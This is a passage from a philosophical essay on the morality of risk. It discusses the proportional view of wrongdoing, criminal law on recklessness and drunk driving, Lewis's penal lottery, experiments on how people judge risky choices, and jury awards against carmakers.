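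The proportional view fits debts of this kind well, as long as we assess them in advance. If we value a death at $10.6 million, as before, Alice owes that much and Yelena owes nothing. But when they reached the light, each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing that amount, an expected debt of $10,600. A driver who took twice the risk would have had twice the expected debt.

Michael Moore objects that if Alice is right to blame herself more than Yelena does, there is no good reason to deny that she is more to blame. This objection assumes that Alice should feel blame, rather than only that she owes something. Parents often feel they ought to pay for a window their child has broken, without thinking they did anything wrong. Alice did do something wrong, so in her case it is easy to confuse what she owes with how much she is to blame. Darren Domsky points out that we not only want Alice to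 feel worse but also judge her more blameworthy. Wolf's account doesn't explain that judgment.

Zimmerman argues that Alice's responsibility is greater than Yelena's in scope but not in degree, because she is responsible for more things, including a death. Rolffs (2023), in *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility*, replies that this does not cover all the ways in which responsibility comes in degrees, and proposes two concepts of responsibility, each with its own scope and degree. If there are two concepts, someone could be "a thousandth as responsible" in one sense but not the other.

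### Recklessness and endangerment in the law

Criminal law takes account of both risks and results. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a set of model laws adopted in 1962, influenced the criminal codes of more than thirty US states. Under section 2.02, someone is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of harm. The disregard must be "a gross deviation from the standard of conduct" of a law-abiding person in his situation. Someone who should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't is only negligent. However, a driver who got himself drunk cannot defend himself against a charge of recklessness by saying he didn't notice a risk he would have noticed sober.

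The Code sets no figure for a "substantial" risk. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law based on the Code, says that the risks people may not ignore cannot be defined precisely. It also quotes the Code's reporter, who explains that taking even a substantial risk need not be reckless if the person has a proper purpose, as a surgeon does. So a one-in-six risk of death may be acceptable in surgery but criminal in Russian roulette.

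Section 211.2 makes it a crime to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". It presumes recklessness and danger if someone knowingly points a gun at another person, whether or not the one pointing it believes it is loaded. The presumption would apply even to the roulette player who chose from 100,000 revolvers. New York's version (Public.Law, *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20*) requires "a substantial risk of serious physical injury".

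Reckless endangerment is a misdemeanor under the Code, with a maximum sentence of one year. If the victim dies, the same conduct is manslaughter, with a maximum of ten years. New York treats drunk driving similarly. A first offense is normally a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail (Vehicle and Traffic Law § 1192), but someone who kills a person by driving drunk commits second-degree vehicular manslaughter and faces up to seven years (Penal Law § 125.12).

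The table shows what the maximum penalty for taking the risk would be if it were the maximum penalty for killing multiplied by the probability of death.

| Law | Actual maximum if nobody dies | Maximum if someone dies | Proportional maximum at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 27,000 | At 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, reckless conduct | 1 year | 10 years | 3.65 days | 3.2 hours | 5.3 minutes |
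| New York, drunk driving | 1 year | 7 years | 2.6 days | 2.3 hours | 3.7 minutes |

The last two columns use the higher and lower estimates for a ten-mile drunk trip. A one-year maximum is proportional to ten years only if the risk is one in ten, and to seven years only if the risk is one in seven. By this standard the Code is too harsh on nearly every drunk driver and too lenient on someone who plays ordinary Russian roulette, where a one-in-six risk would call for twenty months, a sixth of ten years. The comparison is rough, because legislators set maximum sentences with the worst offenders in mind and most people receive much less. The table also leaves out the risk of injury.

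When someone has died, the Code's penalties depend on the killer's state of mind. Negligent homicide carries up to five years in prison, and reckless manslaughter up to ten. A killer who was aware that death was "practically certain" commits murder and may face life in prison. A killing can therefore be a graver crime if the killer thought death was more likely, and Lazar similarly thinks it is a graver wrong. But the difference between negligence and recklessness is whether the killer was aware of the risk, which can be the same size in both cases.

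Results matter less under the Code when someone intends harm. It grades an attempt at the same level as the completed crime, except for the most serious crimes, such as murder. So a person who tries to cause serious injury and fails commits the same grade of felony as one who succeeds, while a reckless person's maximum penalty depends heavily on luck. Henning Jensen gives a reason for treating recklessness and negligence more leniently when nobody is hurt. Everyone takes some risks, and if we blamed every careless person as harshly as those who cause harm, we would demand more care than people can manage. Attempted murder is almost never accidental, so it does not need the same leniency.

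### When a drunk driver commits murder

Under the Code, even a reckless killing is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". In *Drunk Driving* (1985), Steinbock argues that a significant class of drunk drivers who kill meet a standard of this kind. Driving while severely drunk is so dangerous that it may show extreme indifference to human life, and so supply the malice needed for second-degree murder, even though the drivers don't intend to kill anyone. Steinbock thinks their sentences should be comparable to those of other murderers as a matter of justice, whether or not this deters anyone.

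She considers the objection that many of these drivers are alcoholics who cannot help drinking. She answers that they may not be responsible for drinking, but they can still be responsible for deciding to drink and then drive when they know the danger. This answer is most convincing for someone who plans the evening while sober, and less so for someone who first thinks about driving when already too drunk to judge the risk.

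On the proportional view, it is hard to see how driving drunk could show as much indifference to life as other murders do. Even if a drunk driver's chance of killing someone were one in 270, the very generous upper limit given earlier, it would be only a forty-fifth of the risk in Russian roulette. Steinbock could reply that indifference also depends on the driver's reasons, and that someone who accepts this risk to avoid a short wait for a taxi must care very little about other people's lives.

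But he cared just as little before he hit anyone. If Alice showed a murderer's indifference when she drove through the light, so did Yelena. Under the Code, Alice could face life in prison for murder, and Yelena at most a year for reckless endangerment. Indifference can't explain that difference, which makes sense only if the death matters in its own right or there is some other reason to punish people by results.

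### Punishment as a lottery

Lewis proposes such a reason, and it does not require Alice to deserve more than Yelena. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice, but only Dee hits. Lewis suggests that the law gives both men the same punishment, a risk of severe treatment. He calls this kind of punishment a penal lottery. An old example is the decimation of a mutinous regiment, in which each soldier faced a one-in-ten chance of execution.

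He starts with an openly announced lottery and turns it into existing law in six stages:

1. The court sentences an attacker to the same risk of death that he imposed. If his victim had an 80 per cent chance of dying, he draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and dies if he draws a short one.
2. An official draws the straws in secret before the trial.
3. The official announces the result immediately.
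4. Winners serve a short prison sentence, so that everyone takes the trial seriously even when they know that the defendant will live.
5. The official replaces the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, and the attacker loses if the stand-in victim dies.
6. The original crime takes the place of the re-enactment.

At the last stage, an attacker receives the severe punishment if the victim dies and the short sentence if the victim survives, which is how the law already works. Lewis argues that no stage is more or less just than the one before it, so existing practice is just if the open lottery is.

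Alice and Yelena each drew from a thousand straws, of which one was short, and Alice drew the short one. If a driver gets ten years for killing and nothing otherwise, the expected sentence for running the light is

3,650 days / 1,000 = 3.65 days

Punishing people only for the deaths they cause makes each person's expected punishment exactly proportional to the probability of death. A driver who takes twice the risk has twice the expected sentence, even though each driver actually serves either the full sentence or none.

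The court also never needs to know the probability, which is a great advantage because the risk that a particular driver imposes is hard to estimate. Lewis points out that the original crime is automatically a perfect re-enactment of itself. It matches the risk in every sense, including the objective chance, what someone with the criminal's information should have believed, and what the criminal did believe.

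Real sentences are less proportional because drivers who kill nobody can also go to jail. If New York caught every drunk driver who ran a light at this risk and always imposed the maximum, the expected sentence would be

1 year + (6 years / 1,000) ≈ 1 year and 2 days

Doubling the risk would add only about two more days. This fits a fixed wrong plus pH, with the fixed part making up nearly all of the total.

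The lottery also doesn't account for how many people might die. Parfit's nuclear engineer, who might kill a million people, has the same chance of prison as a driver who takes an equal risk of killing one. If the driver's sentence for a death would be ten years, a court would have to impose ten million years on the engineer to make his expected sentence a million times as long.

Lewis stages a debate about whether the lottery is just, and in particular whether it treats equally guilty people equally. Its defender argues that everyone faces the same odds, that we already accept lotteries as fair ways to hand out burdens that are hard to divide, and that we don't adjust prison terms so that cheerful and gloomy prisoners suffer equally. Its critic objects that some of the guilty die while others go free, and that we are the ones who leave their fates to chance. Lewis thinks the defender seems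 to win, but he still suspects that the lottery is unjust and admits he can't say why.

Part of the answer may be that prison time is easy to divide. One kidney can't be shared between two patients, so drawing lots is a fair way to choose who gets it. But ten years in prison can be divided into a thousand terms of 3.65 days. If a thousand people are equally guilty, it seems unfair to make one of them serve all ten years. Lewis says, however, that lotteries can be fair when dividing a burden would be costly, and a thousand trials would cost far more than one.

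### Punishing harm or punishing conduct

Suppose the police catch a thousand drivers who each ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing someone. The state could imprison them all for 3.65 days each, or it could give ten years to each driver who killed someone and let the rest go. The total prison time averages ten years either way. Ferzan and Alexander (2011), in *Results don't Matter*, hold that choosing to risk harm to others for insufficient reasons is both necessary and sufficient for blame and punishment. They would therefore have no reason to single out the drivers who killed someone.

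The two policies might not deter people equally. A drunk driver who thinks he drives well will see almost no chance of killing someone, so a ten-year sentence for killing hardly worries him. A fixed penalty for driving drunk doesn't depend on what he thinks of his driving. Lewis suggests that people may fear losing a game of chance more than an equal risk of losing a game of skill. If so, his lottery is poorly suited to deterring drunk drivers, because they are likely to think of avoiding a crash as a skill.

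In a 1984 paper, the economist Steven Shavell gave four considerations for choosing between liability for harm and regulation of conduct. He was writing about civil damages and safety rules, but his reasons also apply here. Liability has the advantage when the people who create a risk understand it better than the authorities do, as a factory owner may understand his own machines. Regulation has the advantage with drunk driving, because the state has crash statistics and alcohol impairs the driver's judgment.

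Liability also works badly when people can't pay for the harm they might do. A driver with $50,000 in savings loses no more from a $10.6 million bill than from a $50,000 one, so the threat of damages gives him far too little reason to be careful. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent, but the time anyone can spend there is limited.

Shavell's other two considerations are whether people can escape liability and how much each system costs to run. Both are less favourable to regulation in this case. It is usually clear whose car hit a pedestrian, whereas it is often impossible to trace an illness to one polluter. Courts deal with liability only when someone is harmed, while the police would have to stop an enormous number of cars to enforce a rule against drunk driving. Shavell concluded that it often makes sense to use liability and regulation together, as states do when they punish drunk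 driving and punish it more if someone dies.

A fixed penalty doesn't remove luck either, because the police catch so few drunk drivers. On the lower estimate of the risk, the proportional penalty for a ten-mile trip is five minutes in prison, which is too short to justify a trial. There are roughly 2,700 trips for every arrest, and to make up for those that go unpunished, as the economists' $8,000 fine was meant to do, the penalty would have to be about ten days. One driver would then spend ten days in prison while thousands of others who took the same risk went unpunished. That is also a lottery, in which punishment depends on whether a driver is caught instead of whether the driver hits someone.

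## How people judge risky acts in experiments

Arguments about risk often depend on what most people would think of a roulette player or a drunk driver. Psychologists have tested such judgements and found that they match expected harm closely in some tasks but not in others.

### Killing some people to save others

Most experiments on moral dilemmas ask whether someone may kill one person to save five. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, varied the numbers of people and the probabilities instead. Each participant read one story and rated how confident they were that the person in it should act, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

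In the first study, 110 people considered a plan that would save others from a terrorist attack but kill bystanders. The average rating was −2.2 for killing 99 people to save 100, 0.1 for killing one to save two, and 2.2 for killing one to save a hundred. Another group read about a plan that would certainly save two people and had a 2 per cent chance of killing one. They gave it 2.0, almost the same as for killing one to save a hundred, which also saves a hundred lives for each expected death.

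People seemed to respond to the ratio of people killed to people saved, not to the net number of lives saved. In two further studies, with 135 and 129 people, participants rated killing 100 to save 200 nearly the same as killing one to save two.

In a larger study, 616 people judged whether Bob should fire a rocket to destroy a missile that would otherwise kill everyone in a house. The rocket might kill people standing in a field. The table gives the average ratings.

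| Chance that the rocket kills the people in the field | Saves 5, expected deaths 4 | Saves 2, expected deaths 1 | Saves 5, expected deaths 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.58 | 1.98 | 3.17 |
| 10% | 1.17 | 1.36 | 2.57 |
| 20% | 1.83 | 1.45 | 2.94 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 2.21 | 3.34 |
| 80% | 2.00 | – | – |
| 100% | 1.12 | 2.18 | 2.81 |

The ratings rise from left to right, as the rocket saves more people for each expected death, but show no clear trend from top to bottom. When the rocket would save five people, participants rated a 1 per cent chance of killing a hundred about as acceptable as killing one for certain, as would be expected if they judged risks by multiplying deaths by their probability.

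But in each column the number of people in the field falls as the probability rises, so participants who paid little attention to either would also produce a flat column. Two of the cases provide a better test, because in both the rocket saves five people and endangers five. The average rating was 2.94 when the chance of killing them was 20 per cent and 2.00 when it was 80 per cent. Quadrupling the probability lowered the average by less than a tenth of the scale. Even that difference may be partly noise, because another group rated certainly killing four people to save five at 2.00, while the first group had rated the same choice at 1.12.

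These ratings also measure how confident people are that an act is wrong, not how wrong they think it is. Someone can be equally sure that two acts are wrong and still think one is far worse. Ryazanov and colleagues chose the scale partly because many moral theorists deny that acts can be more or less wrong, whereas the proportional view asserts that they can be.

They conclude that people's judgements fit threshold deontology, which holds that there is a constraint against killing that enough good can override. If the threshold is a ratio of expected lives, this is the same as Huemer's rule, which gives killing a finite weight and multiplies that weight by probability. But each participant judged only one case, so we can't tell from the averages whether any individual has such a threshold.

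People treated uncertain benefits differently. In a study of 603 people, the rocket was certain to kill, and the chance that the missile would hit the house varied. The average rating rose from −0.4 when that chance was 1 per cent to 2.6 when it was 100 per cent, although the expected number of lives saved stayed the same. Killing four people to save five for certain was favoured by 72 per cent, but only 27 per cent favoured killing four for a 1 per cent chance of saving 500.

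Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people may think the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, which leaves us some choice about whom to help and how. A simpler explanation is that with a 1 per cent chance of a hit, the four people will almost certainly die for nothing. Either way, the result is a problem for expected utility as a description of how people judge, since expected utility treats harms and benefits alike. It is less of a problem for the proportional view, which is only about the wrong of risking harm.

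### Expected lives in the brain

Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, looked for signs in brain activity that people multiply the number of lives at risk by the probability of death. They scanned 34 people as they chose between saving one person for certain and trying to save a larger group. They varied the size of the group and the chance that its members would die without help. People stuck in a building, for example, might escape by themselves.

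According to Harvard Gazette's *Major moral decisions use general-purpose brain circuits to manage uncertainty* (2010), activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the number of lives multiplied by the probability of saving them, while other regions tracked the number and the probability separately. Greene compared this to deciding whether an extended warranty on a new car is worth a few hundred dollars.

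This is some evidence that people can combine the two quantities when lives are at stake, but it doesn't show that their judgements follow the product. In the rocket study, judgements didn't follow it when the benefit was uncertain. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* adds that the expected number of lives is the same for everyone who faces a given choice, so it can't explain why different people choose differently. The participants were deciding whom to save, which may also be quite unlike deciding whether to put someone in danger.

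### Raising a risk to certainty

On the proportional view, adding 25 percentage points to someone's risk of death is equally wrong whether the risk was 0 or 75 per cent to begin with. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, tested this in the first of seven studies, which had 1,019 participants. Some of them considered a plan that would save two people by increasing the risk to four bystanders. The average ratings, on the same scale from −5 to 5, were

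- 1.55 for raising the risk from 0 to 25 per cent
- 1.19 for raising it from 25 to 50 per cent
- 0.89 for raising it from 50 to 75 per cent
- −0.55 for raising it from 75 to 100 per cent.

Each plan adds one expected death, but people on balance opposed the last one and favoured the others. When the plan instead reduced a group's risk by 25 percentage points but led to one death, the group's starting risk made no significant difference to people's judgments.

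*Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes a more extreme version in which participants had to choose between raising four bystanders' risk of death from 0 to 95 per cent and raising it from 95 to 100 per cent. They showed no significant preference, although the first option adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second only 0.2, which makes the first 19 times as wrong on the proportional view.

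One explanation is that people find it especially bad to take away someone's last chance of survival. This is close to Steuwer's view that a doomed person has a stronger complaint than a luckless one. But it doesn't explain why participants also preferred raising a risk from 5 to 50 per cent to raising it from 50 to 95 per cent, since neither increase makes death certain. That preference fits the idea that the wrong grows faster than the probability, as in the formula 100p² used earlier for the extra wrong of exposing someone to a risk.

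The pattern isn't simply a mistake about numbers. In choices between lotteries, people tend to react more strongly to changes near 0 and 100 per cent than to changes in the middle. This would explain why participants disliked raising a risk to 100 per cent, but it also predicts that they should especially dislike raising a risk from 0, which was the plan they liked best. And when the same researchers asked about gains and losses of money, it didn't matter where on the scale the change occurred.

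Even if the participants meant what they said, they may have been wrong. Suppose a thousand people must each choose between raising four bystanders' risk of death from 0 to 95 percent and raising it from 95 to 100 percent. They will kill about 3,800 bystanders who would have lived if they all choose the first option, and about 200 if they all choose the second. It is hard to believe that these options are equally bad, and no survey could show that they are.

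### Comparing two plans side by side

People may also judge a plan differently when they can see the alternative. Nelkin and colleagues describe two rockets that would each save two people. Rocket X is certain to kill one bystander, and Rocket Y has a 25 per cent chance of killing four. Participants who saw only one rocket rated X and Y about the same. Those who chose between them preferred Rocket Y, and participants in similar experiments were willing to accept more expected deaths to avoid concentrating the risk on one person.

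Nelkin and colleagues point out that these answers are consistent, since someone can be equally confident that each rocket is better than doing nothing and still think one is better than the other. But this weakens the earlier evidence for multiplication. If people see a difference between two plans only when they compare them, equal ratings from separate groups don't show that people consider the plans equally wrong.

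Nelkin and colleagues take the choice of Rocket Y to show that people want to spread risk. Rocket Y does reduce the greatest risk that anyone bears from 100 to 25 per cent, as ex ante contractualists would recommend, but it also gives a 75 per cent chance that nobody dies, which could explain the choice instead. A third rocket, certain to kill one of four people chosen at random, would separate the two explanations. People who want to spread risk should prefer it to Rocket X, while people who are hoping that nobody dies should have no preference between the two.

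### Very small risks

The smallest risk in the rocket experiments was 1 per cent, 270 times the higher estimate for a drunk trip. The results may not extend to risks as small as that of a drunk trip, because people reason badly about such small risks. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes studies of household products in which consumers would pay far more to reduce a risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than for larger reductions that left some risk.

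People also don't always believe the probabilities they read, which may explain some of the horror at low-risk Russian roulette. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, studied how participants' own probability estimates related to their choices. Someone who refuses to push a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley may doubt that his body would stop it. Ryazanov and colleagues cite evidence that even when a story calls an outcome certain, people often assume its probability is below 100 per cent.

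None of these experiments measured how wrong people think a harmless risk is at different probabilities, which would be the most direct test of the proportional view. Suppose participants scored two roulette players whose guns didn't fire, one with a one-in-six chance of killing and the other with a one-in-600,000 chance. On the proportional view, the second player should score almost nothing, but if a fixed wrong of 50 is added to each risk, he should score a third as much as the first.

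If participants gave him a third, they might believe in a fixed wrong, or they might not have grasped how small one in 600,000 is. Asking them how many people would die in 600,000 such games would help tell which. Someone who answered "about one" and still gave him a third would at least have understood the number.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

To test whether people judge a risky act as worse when harm is more likely, experimenters would have to tell participants that nobody was hurt, because outcomes affect how people judge decisions. In the five studies reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), undergraduates read descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, together with their results. They rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave higher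 ratings when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had.

The first of these studies had only 20 participants, who each judged both good and bad outcomes. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people, who each saw only one outcome, and found the same bias.

People can think a decision was bad without thinking it was morally wrong. The psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2008 that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on what someone believed and intended, while judgements of blame and punishment also depend on whether that person caused harm. Consistent with this, many people can think that Alice and Yelena, the two drunk drivers who ran red lights, did something equally wrong and still want a longer sentence for Alice, who killed someone.

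In 2019 Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery challenged the assumption that people believe in moral luck. When the same participants judged a lucky and an unlucky person together, the great majority considered the two equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong, though the punishment they chose depended more on the outcome. When separate groups judged the two, the outcome affected every judgement, apparently because people who read about a bad result thought it had been more probable.

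If that is right, people who condemn Alice more may be judging her by the risk they think she took. Judging her this way would fit the proportional view, but they would be mistaken about the probability of harm.

### Juries and companies that calculate expected deaths

A jury judges a company after someone has been hurt, and the company may have written down beforehand how many deaths it expected. On the proportional view, the wrong of selling a dangerous car depends on the expected harm, whether or not the company calculated it. Viscusi describes two experiments, with 489 and 206 jury-eligible adults, in which making that calculation seemed to affect how participants judged the company.

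In each scenario in the table, a carmaker had not adopted a safer electrical design that would have cost $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in all, and prevented ten expected deaths. The design would thus have cost $4 million per life saved and removed a one-in-10,000 risk of death per vehicle. Participants learned that a court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. They then decided whether to add punitive damages, meant to punish the company, and how much to award.

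| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Used an analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Used an analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as the regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
| Used an analysis and explained how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

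The expected number of deaths was ten in every case, but the median award ranged from $1 million to $10 million. What the companies knew might explain part of the difference. The company that did no analysis thought there might be some risk but did not believe it was significant, and the law usually punishes recklessness more than negligence.

Both companies had done the analysis, so a difference in knowledge can't explain why the one that valued lives at $3 million got a larger penalty than the one that used $800,000. Viscusi suggests that jurors took the company's figure as a starting point and went above it, to give the company a stronger incentive than it already had. If so, the award is a poor measure of how wrong jurors thought the decision was, because two equally angry jurors could choose very different sums after reading different figures.

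In a real case in 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over a fuel-tank fire. The company had estimated that preventing such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, and the plaintiffs put the cost of a safer design at $8.59. One juror said, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

But General Motors had valued each life at $200,000, when economists were using $7 million. Viscusi calculates that at the economists' figure, the safer design was worth $77 per car, about nine times its cost. Someone who multiplied harm by probability would therefore also have condemned the decision, though they might not have awarded $4.8 billion.

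Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* discusses a 1994 crash in which a six-year-old boy died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened. A new latch part would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases may compare the 50 cents with the death of a particular child and ignore how unlikely the accident was. This would be outcome bias, and it would make omitting almost any safety feature look outrageous after someone has died.

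In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible citizens, whose errors were greatest when a large loss was very improbable. An error here means a departure from the legal rules on negligence, which already weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk it would remove. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether those rules are the right measure of a moral wrong.
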